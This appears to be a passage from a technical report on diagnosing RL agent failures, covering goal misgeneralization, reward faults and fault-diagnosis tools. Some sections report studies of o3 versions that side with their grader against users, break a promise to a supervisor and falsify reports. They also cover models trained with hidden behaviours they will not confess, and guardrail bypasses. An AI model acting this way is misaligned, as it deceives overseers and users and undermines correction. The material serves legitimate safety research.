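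One can partly avoid this problem by changing features that stayed fixed during training, without a particular rival goal in mind. With 20 such features, changing one at a time takes 20 tests, but testing every pair takes another 190, and there are about a million possible combinations. An agent's own behavior can also create a situation it hasn't trained on. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees that grew back more slowly when few were left. Early on, the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less.

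### Preventing it without naming the rival goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses an adversary during training to look for situations that reveal whether the agent learned the wrong goal. Regret is the highest possible return in a level minus the agent's return, and the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret is high.

Suppose the adversary can put the coin at the end of the level, in the middle, or in a sealed room. An agent that always runs right and misses the coin in the middle gets returns of 10, 0 and 0. The best possible returns are 10, 10 and 0, so the agent's regret is 0, 10 and 0, and an adversary that maximizes regret picks the level with the coin in the middle. An adversary that minimizes return might pick the sealed room, which teaches the agent nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that training on levels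 chosen for high regret helps mitigate goal misgeneralization, and that training on levels chosen for low return can still produce it when some levels have a low maximum return.

The method doesn't require anyone to guess that the agent is running to the right instead of seeking the coin, but it does require a level generator that can move the coin. It also needs the correct reward in every level it generates and a decent estimate of the best possible return. Both are easy to get when the task is reaching a coin and hard when it is writing an essay.

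Another proposal, from Shah and colleagues, is to train several models of the reward that all fit the training data and ask a person whenever their predictions differ. In CoinRun, one model might predict a reward at the coin and another at the wall, and their predictions would differ on a level where the coin had been moved. But it is hard to get models that differ in this way. Every seed that Langosco and colleagues trained produced an agent that ran past the coin, so models that differed only in their seeds would probably have made the same wrong prediction. An agent that acts only when all the models' predictions match may also ask for help too often to be useful.

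The diagnosis can also depend on when training stops. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trained an agent to find cheese that was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent first drifted up and left, then headed firmly for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. Stopping in the middle stage would leave an optimizer fault by the criteria used here, because the agent could still earn more reward in training, even though its behavior would look like goal misgeneralization. The repair would be to keep training.

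### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

Language models can misgeneralize a task without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of asking for the values of two unknowns in an expression and then evaluating it. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering.

When a reward is involved, it is harder to tell what went wrong. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human judgements to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have had little training on harmful requests and learned to be informative whatever the question. However, OpenAI had told the people who judged its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may well have preferred such advice, in which case the fault was in the reward. Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

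For current models, the unintended goal that worries researchers most is the reward itself. A model may learn to do whatever it believes its grader will reward, which looks exactly like doing what its developers want as long as the grader scores correctly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a test in which the two goals lead to different behavior.

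They make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader favours a certain way of writing Python code and users favour the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If R₁ is how often the first copy writes code in that style and R₂ is how often the second does, the measure is

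gap = ln(R₁ ÷ (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ ÷ (1 − R₂)),

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure from flattening out when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

The documents have to describe the preferences of both the users and the grader. When documents in early trials described only one, models reasoned that if the grader liked a style, users probably did too, so a model trying to please users behaved like one trying to please the grader. Putting the preferences in the prompt doesn't work well either, because capable models recognize the test and choose what they think the testers want to see.

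Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. They think this version had learned its preference weakly and that the original model already favoured the grader. Even on those tasks, the version leaned more towards users than the original model did, so comparing versions of a model is probably more reliable than testing one alone.

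They then applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that the trend arose only because later versions were better at absorbing documents. The trend was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

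In another experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents had the grader rewarding task completion | Broke its promise when they had the grader rewarding honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
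| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% does not show that they taught it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task done. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

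### Which traits spread in training

A habit can spread through training even if the reward never refers to it, as long as it tends to occur in answers that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If w is the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability before rescaling, and s is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, the part due to selection is

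change in the trait's share = Cov(w, s) ÷ average of w.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention the grader. These answers are right 70% of the time, the others are right 50% of the time, and each update multiplies the probability of a right answer by 1.1. The average factor is then 1.07 for answers that mention the grader and 1.05 for the rest. One update raises the share of answers that mention the grader from 10% to only 10.17%, but if the success rates stayed the same, it would reach about 83% after 200 updates. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* trained a simple policy with GRPO and found that, as predicted, traits that accompanied good actions became more common and traits that accompanied bad ones became rarer.

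*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing models in similar terms, as sets of computations that affect what the model does and gain or lose influence through training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reward seeking. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely.

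Training in many environments can favor a general strategy over tricks that each work in only one. As a rough calculation, suppose a run has 1,000 updates. A trick that works in only one environment gains 3% on its rivals with each update there, while working out what the grader rewards gains 1% with each update in any environment. If there is only one environment, the trick wins easily. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each trick gets 10 updates and grows by a factor of 1.34. The general strategy still gets all 1,000 and grows by a factor of about 21,000, so it can win even if it starts out 10,000 times rarer. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety can also make up for a low starting probability.

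But checking one's arithmetic and reading instructions carefully are also strategies that work everywhere, and the same calculation favours them along with reward seeking. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect agents to learn general strategies, but experiments such as the one on o3 are needed to show whether reward seeking is one of them.

### Misgeneralized goal or reward fault?

Reward seeking is arguably a misgeneralized goal. If the grader never makes a mistake, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so there is nothing in the reward to fix. The models behave differently only later, when the grader is absent or wrong. Højmark and colleagues themselves compare this to CoinRun. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly says that tampering with the reward can count as goal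 misgeneralization.

The argument for a reward fault is that real graders make mistakes. When a grader accepts a hack, a model that follows the grader earns more reward than one that follows its developers, so training directly favours following the grader. Højmark and colleagues' results support this. In models trained to exploit tests, the average shift towards the grader on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Langosco and colleagues' distinction also supports the argument, since a misgeneralizing agent earns little reward in new situations, while a reward seeker earns plenty wherever a grader is present.

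Under the criteria used here, the reward was at fault if the model learned to exploit a loophole in its graders, and the model misgeneralized if it came to seek reward even though there was no such loophole. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the two faults can occur together, and they probably often do in large training runs with thousands of imperfect graders. For o3, the published results don't show how much of the trend came from loopholes. Training two copies on the same tasks, one with the known loopholes closed, and comparing their gaps would give some idea.

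Closing the loopholes is a sensible first fix in either case, but it may not be enough. In CoinRun, a designer can build a training level where running right earns nothing. Adding tasks with accurate graders doesn't do the same for reward seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward on all of them. If the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* is right, adding such tasks could even make reward seeking more common.

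## How well current diagnostic tools tell the sources apart

Each check in the previous sections tests for one source of failure, and a person has to choose the check and interpret the result. Several tools automate part of this work, which can involve detection (noticing that something is wrong), localization (finding the component at fault), or repair (making the agent do its task). A tool can be good at detection and poor at localization, so interpreting its score requires knowing which of these the test measured and which faults it included.

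### Reading the code

Nikanjam and colleagues built a tool called DRLinter to find the kinds of faults listed in their taxonomy. It reads a program's code without running it and turns the code into a graph, whose nodes stand for parts such as the environment, the exploration step and DQN's two networks. It searches the graph for patterns that indicate faults. For example, if the code sets up an environment but never advances it to the next state, a node is missing from the graph. The check takes about two seconds, but DRLinter handles only DQN programs written with two particular libraries.

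DRLinter's warnings identify a type of fault, such as a missing exploration step, so it localizes faults as well as detecting them. The developer still has to make the repair, for instance by working out a better exploration rate.

Nikanjam and colleagues tested DRLinter on 21 faulty programs. They made 15 of these by planting faults in a working CartPole program, mainly to check that DRLinter itself worked, and it found the fault every time. The other six were real programs from Stack Overflow. In these, DRLinter found 75% of the known faults (recall), and all its warnings were correct (100% precision). Four of the six had exploration faults, and another already produced an error message. Since all 21 programs were faulty, the test doesn't show how often DRLinter would raise a false alarm on correct code.

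DRLinter can't find bad rewards because its rules come from a taxonomy that excludes them. It also misses faults that appear only when the program runs, such as a sensor that reads too high.

### Watching the training run

RLExplorer, the tool from Bouchoucha and colleagues, monitors training as it happens. It records rewards, observations, actions, network weights and the exploration rate, and compares them with thresholds the user can change. By default, for example, it warns if observations fall outside −10 to 10. Each warning includes an explanation of likely causes and suggested remedies. Monitoring made the test programs run about 16% longer on average.

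Bouchoucha and colleagues ran RLExplorer on 11 real programs from Stack Overflow with 12 known faults. Its warnings matched the accepted answer for 10 of the 12, or 83%. With so few faults, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 55% to 95%. Nine of the 11 programs were for CartPole, and ten used DQN or a close variant. The remaining program used a policy-gradient method and computed its discounted rewards wrongly. RLExplorer warned that the reward was far below the maximum, but it didn't identify the calculation as the cause.

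The other missed fault was the lack of an activation function in a program for Pong. DRLinter was tested on the same program, and both tools found its exploration fault but not the missing activation function. Four of the six real programs in DRLinter's test were also in RLExplorer's, so the two scores are not independent evidence.

By the five criteria, at least 11 of the 12 faults are optimizer faults. The possible exception is a missing end-of-episode signal, which could come from the environment or the learning code. Blaming the optimizer every time would therefore have identified the right source in at least 11 cases. RLExplorer's score shows that it can distinguish some optimizer faults from each other, but the test included too few other faults to show whether it can tell optimizer faults from reward or observation faults.

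Bouchoucha and colleagues also asked 15 practitioners to find five faults planted in a DQN program for CartPole. The participants found 0.87 faults on average without RLExplorer and 3.13 with it. Six participants found none without the tool.

RLExplorer probably helped, but the study makes it hard to tell how much. Every participant worked for 15 minutes without the tool and then 10 minutes with it, so they already knew the program by the time they used the tool. The researchers had also marked where the faults were in the code, and participants had to explain what was wrong there, which is easier than finding a fault in an unmarked program. All five faults were optimizer faults, such as an exploration rate that fell too quickly.

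Some of RLExplorer's warnings list causes that belong to different sources:

| Symptom | Causes that RLExplorer gives | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats an action or a sequence of actions | It is stuck in a local optimum, or has found an endless supply of random novelty | Optimizer or reward |
| The randomness of its actions drops sharply | It considers only immediate rewards and has stopped exploring | Optimizer, or reward if the discount is part of the task |
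| The environment returns invalid numbers | The environment has a design error, or a terminal state is missing | Environment, or optimizer if the learning code loses the ending |
| The network's outputs for fixed inputs change sharply between updates | New observations differ from earlier ones | Observation, environment, or no fault if the agent has reached a new area |

Most of the other warnings list only causes in the optimizer, even when another source could produce the same symptom. For example, RLExplorer lists a wrong exploration rate as a possible cause of rewards that stay erratic, but an agent that can't see the fish in Seaquest might also earn erratic rewards. Bouchoucha and colleagues acknowledge that a symptom often has several possible causes and that their explanations may not always hold.

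A correct detection can therefore lead to the wrong repair. RLExplorer might detect that the CoastRunners boat repeats the same movements and suggest a local optimum as the cause, which would lead the developer to add exploration. But the boat had already found a behaviour that scored higher than racing, so more exploration would not have made it race.

In the treasure game, RLExplorer's check for rewards stuck at a low level would probably raise an alarm for five of the six faults if the developer entered the correct maximum reward. It would miss the misleading layouts, because the agent trained on them earned the full reward.

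### Planting faults with muPRL

Testing a diagnostic tool requires faults with known causes. The muPRL tool can supply some of them through fault injection, deliberately putting a fault into a working system. Thomas and colleagues derived 15 kinds of change from their catalogue of real faults and implemented eight.

Thomas and colleagues used muPRL to measure the quality of tests for trained agents, not to diagnose faults. It applies mutation testing, a software engineering method based on the idea that good tests should fail when someone breaks the program. For each change in settings, they trained ten agents with the original settings and ten with the changed settings, using the same seeds. They then compared each pair's successes and failures from a set of starting positions. The mutation score is the average share of pairs in which the changed agent failed significantly more often, excluding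 pairs in which the original agent did worse.

To see whether this score could tell good tests from bad ones, Thomas and colleagues compared easy starting positions with positions chosen to make the changed agents fail. They calculated

sensitivity = (score of the strong tests − score of the weak tests) ÷ score of the strong tests.

With PPO on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the strong tests scored 0.73 on average and the weak ones 0.08, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.9. The planted faults therefore helped show which tests could detect a worse agent, but neither set of tests had to identify the cause.

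All eight changes implemented in muPRL affect training settings, such as the discount factor or how often the network updates. Thomas and colleagues left out changes such as making rewards sparse or removing the normalization of observations, because these would need new code for each environment. Testing a diagnostic tool on muPRL's faults would therefore cover almost nothing but optimizer faults.

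Planted faults can also be harmless. With PPO on CartPole, only about 10% of the changed configurations made agents detectably worse, even from the starting positions used in training. Anyone using planted faults to score diagnostic tools should first check that each fault causes a failure. Otherwise, a tool could lose points for correctly reporting that the agent works.

### Scores on unfamiliar programs

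A tool trained on examples can do well in a test by recognizing the program instead of the fault. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) measured this effect with 5,542 training runs from 38 programs, each with a planted fault. The main task was to choose between four types of fault using measurements such as loss and accuracy from the first five epochs (passes through the training data).

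Jahan first split the runs at random, so the classifier was trained and tested on different runs of the same programs. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each fault type equal weight, was 0.469. When Jahan instead tested it on programs left out of training entirely, the accuracy fell to 0.279, with a 95% interval of 0.232 to 0.319 that includes the 0.25 expected from guessing.

Scores dropped even more for two existing tools, DeepFD and DEFault. With their original classifiers, both scored above 0.65 on familiar programs but about 0.32 on unfamiliar ones.

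To find out why, Jahan shuffled the fault labels among the runs of each program. This removed any link between a run's label and its actual fault but kept each program's mix of labels. On a version of the task with six fault types, a classifier trained on the shuffled labels still scored 0.41, compared with 0.47 for one trained on the real labels. It could have learned, for example, that one program's runs usually had layer faults and another's usually had bad settings. A separate classifier identified which of the 38 programs a run came from 62% of the time, compared with less than 3% for guessing.

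Fixed rules don't learn to recognize programs, but they can be too general to identify the type of fault. The rules in AutoTrainer, another tool, raised at least one alarm in 94% of the runs, and the rules in DeepDiagnosis did so in every run. Alarms occurred with every type of fault, so they couldn't be used to tell the types apart.

Detecting a fault worked much better than naming it. Jahan also tested whether a classifier could tell, after one epoch, which runs had an exploding loss. On unfamiliar programs, it ranked an unstable run above a stable one 91.8% of the time, or 97.7% with added measurements of the loss's curvature. This task is comparatively easy because the loss had already exploded in 96% of the unstable runs by the end of that epoch.

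Extra measurements don't always help. Another task was to detect large gaps between training and validation accuracy. On a shared set of programs, adding measurements of the gradients, activations and learning rate raised the classifier's ranking score from 0.90 to 0.97 on familiar programs but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.78 on unfamiliar ones. The intervals were wide, so the drop may be due to chance, but the improvement didn't carry over to unfamiliar programs in this sample.

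Jahan's programs are feed-forward, recurrent and convolutional networks, and the study doesn't describe any of them as reinforcement learning. Its exact scores therefore don't apply to reinforcement learning agents. The main task's four fault types (layers, settings, loss functions and optimization) would also all count as optimizer faults in this report. But the problem with the test design could easily arise in reinforcement learning. A classifier might learn to recognize CartPole's short episodes and steady rewards and associate them with whichever faults its designers had planted there.

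RLExplorer's fixed thresholds have a related weakness. For example, one threshold triggers a warning if the spread of the rewards changes too quickly late in training. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply this rate of change by ten and might trigger the warning, even though the ranking of policies would stay the same. Developers can adjust the threshold, but to do so they need to know what a healthy run looks like in their environment.

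### Finding faults in agent traces

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find faults in records of other agents' work. They ran five applications, including one that writes database queries and one that writes books, and planted ten types of fault. These included tools that failed or responded slowly, corrupted outputs, requests sent to the wrong agent and guardrails that let forbidden requests through. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, has 250 records with planted faults and 25 without.

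Each model received a summary of the trace with one line per step, ranked the possible faults and cited the steps that supported its answer. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It named the right component in 31% of the traces that had a labelled location, and both the type and the component in 22%.

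Faults that left an error message were easy to identify. DeepSeek-v4-pro included the correct fault in its top three guesses in 24 of 25 cases where a tool had failed, but in only one of 25 where a guardrail had been bypassed. The bypasses were hard to identify because the trace recorded only that the guardrail had approved the request, not that it should have refused. The model correctly classified 22 of the 25 traces without a fault.

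Comparing a faulty run with a normal run of the same task helped diagnose some faults. Adding a normal run increased how often Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, ranked the right fault in its top three, by 55 percentage points for oversized context and 35 points for slow tools. It didn't help with bypassed guardrails, because the guardrail had approved the request in the normal run too. A scripted policy also helps by providing a run for comparison.

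These results apply only partly to reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues planted their faults while finished agents were running, so the benchmark has no reward or optimizer faults and no cases of goal misgeneralization. Most of its faults would count as environment faults, and corrupted or oversized outputs could count as observation faults. The same faults could occur while a language model trains in a sandbox.

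The scores may also understate what current models can do. The study tested DeepSeek-v4-pro and four Qwen models with at most 14 billion parameters, but no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The models could only read the trace, whereas a real debugger could rerun a suspicious step.

### Explaining an agent's choices

Some methods try to explain an agent's behaviour instead of looking for known faults. One creates a counterfactual state, an altered version of what the agent saw in which it would have acted differently. If moving an enemy changes the agent's action, the enemy's position probably mattered.

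Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tested whether such pictures could help people find a flawed agent. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which the player's ship shoots at approaching aliens. One agent could see the whole screen, but the flawed one could not see its own ship. Their average scores were almost the same, and people could not tell them apart by watching them play.

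The study had 60 participants, none of them experts in machine learning. They watched a video of each agent and guessed which one was flawed, then looked at ten explanations for each agent and guessed again. According to Rachum and colleagues, the explanations raised the share who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. In the pictures for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, which suggested that its position did not affect the agent's choices.

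Half of the participants saw altered images generated by a neural network, and the other half saw the most similar real frame in which the agent had acted differently. Both groups improved significantly, so a team may not need an elaborate image generator.

The participants had an easier task than a developer would, because they knew that one of the two agents had a faulty sensor and they chose the missing object from a list of four. The study therefore tested how well people could locate what they already knew was an observation fault.

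The pictures might not have identified the source without that hint. An agent may ignore its ship because the ship is missing from the input (an observation fault) or because training never taught it to use the ship's position (an optimizer fault). The ship could stay still in the pictures in both cases. Looking at the input directly would tell the two faults apart, and is quicker than generating explanations.

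A single image is weak evidence of whether an agent is flawed. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) compared two ways of generating the images for a similar pair of Space Invaders agents, one normal and one flawed. Neither method moved the ship in the flawed agent's images, but both moved it in only some of the normal agent's images, so a ship that stays still in one image could belong to either agent.

Video alone would have revealed some of the other flaws that Olson and colleagues considered. An agent that could not see bullets hid under the barriers most of the time, and one that could see only half the screen stayed in that half. They chose the missing ship because it was hard to notice, so the study shows how explanations can help with subtle flaws but doesn't measure their average benefit.

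### Scoring explanations by the repair

Rachum and colleagues propose testing explanation methods by whether they help someone repair an agent. In their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, a language model gets the code of a broken agent and one explanation method. It can run experiments, change the code and retrain the agent before submitting a repair. A separate system then measures the repaired agent's performance and calculates

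repair score = (repaired − broken) ÷ (healthy − broken),

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. If the broken agent earns 2, the healthy one 10 and the repaired one 8, the score is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

The main result for each method is how much better a model does with the method's explanation than a model with the same access but no explanation, since a model that programs well might fix the agent without help. Another model receives a plain description of the fault, which shows how hard the agent is to fix once the diagnosis is known. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six attempts for each combination of fault and method.

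The planned faults cover several sources, including clipped rewards, a discount factor set too low and a faulty temperature sensor. Some agents have no bug but face new conditions, such as traffic controllers trained on quiet roads and now facing rush hour. When Rachum and colleagues posted the design in August 2026, they had no results and named a pilot as the next step. They predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

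A model could earn a perfect repair score without finding the source of the failure. In the treasure game, the agent with a discount of 0.3 takes the small treasure because it values the large one at only 0.27. Raising the large treasure's training reward from 10 to 40 raises that value to 1.08, just enough for the agent to prefer it. The repaired agent would then score perfectly in the original game, even though its discount would still be wrong. Rachum and colleagues don't plan to score whether the model identified the cause, because they expect such judgements to be subjective.

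Some evidence suggests that explanations can support repairs. Rachum and colleagues cite LEGIBLE, a 2025 method that improved an agent's total reward by up to 273% in a simulated highway task without retraining it. The LEGIBLE study tested a single method, so it doesn't show whether another explanation would have worked better.

### When a good tool doesn't help the investigator

A tool can produce useful evidence that the person or model using it fails to act on. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied this by training 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The models usually would not admit to these behaviours when asked. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

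With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. When the investigator wrote the openings itself, it succeeded about as often as with chat alone. A tool that altered the suspect model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

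Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced informative output when tested separately but didn't help the investigator. It sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or didn't draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools.

An average score also may not show which problems a tool helps detect. Petri, which generates test conversations automatically, slightly lowered the overall success rate, to 30.9%. But when the investigator had Petri's summaries, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. It detected a hidden concern with animal welfare in 37 of 64 attempts with Petri and 60 without it.

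Results also depended on how the suspect models had learned their behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained with documents describing the behaviour. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. As in Jahan's study, a high score on one group of models may not carry over to another.

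*AuditBench* tests whether an investigator can work out what a model tends to do, which is also part of diagnosing goal misgeneralization. But Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviours into the models directly, without reinforcement learning, and the investigator had to name the behaviour but not its cause. If the investigator correctly reports that a model flatters users, the developer still doesn't know whether the reward favoured flattery or the model generalized badly from a sound reward.

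### Which tools cover which sources

In the table below, "tested" means a study measured whether the tool, or someone using it, could identify a fault from that source, whether or not the tool did well. "Untested" means the tool could plausibly help but no study has measured this, and "unable" means it lacks the necessary information or rules.

| Source | DRLinter | RLExplorer | Counterfactual pictures | Models reading agent traces | EvalXRL's coding model | *AuditBench* investigator |
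|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Tested, only for resets and endings | Tested, on one doubtful case | Untested | Tested | Untested | Unable |
| Reward | Unable | Unable | Untested | Untested | Untested | Unable |
| Observation | Unable | Untested | Tested, on one flaw | Tested | Untested | Unable |
| Optimizer | Tested | Tested | Untested | Unable | Untested | Unable |
| Goal misgeneralization | Unable | Unable | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

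RLExplorer can't identify reward faults because it has no measure of intended performance. It may detect odd behaviour, but it can't determine whether the designer wanted it. The *AuditBench* investigator can find an unwanted goal, but no study has tested whether it can find one that arose from a sound reward, as happens in goal misgeneralization.

More specialized tests fill some of the gaps. Polynomial invariants can identify wrong physical constants, probe environments can expose bugs in the learning code, and contrastive-belief tests can reveal reward seeking. But an investigator has to suspect the right source before knowing which test to use.

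None of these studies counted how often people or tools mistake one of the five sources for another, so nobody can rank the confusions by frequency. The pairs below recur in the cases and experiments from earlier sections.

| Easily confused sources | What both can produce | A test that can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and optimizer | A low, flat return when a better policy exists | Run a script that uses only the agent's observations |
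| Environment and reward | A high return for an unwanted trick | Correct the environment and replay the trick |
| Environment and optimizer | Wrong values caused by lost or confused episode endings | Compare the environment's ending signals with the targets in the learning code |
| Reward and goal misgeneralization | Skilful pursuit of an unwanted goal | Check whether that behaviour earned more than the intended one in training |
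| Observation and goal misgeneralization | Purposeful but wrong behaviour after deployment | Check the sensors, then run the same raw states through the training and deployment code |
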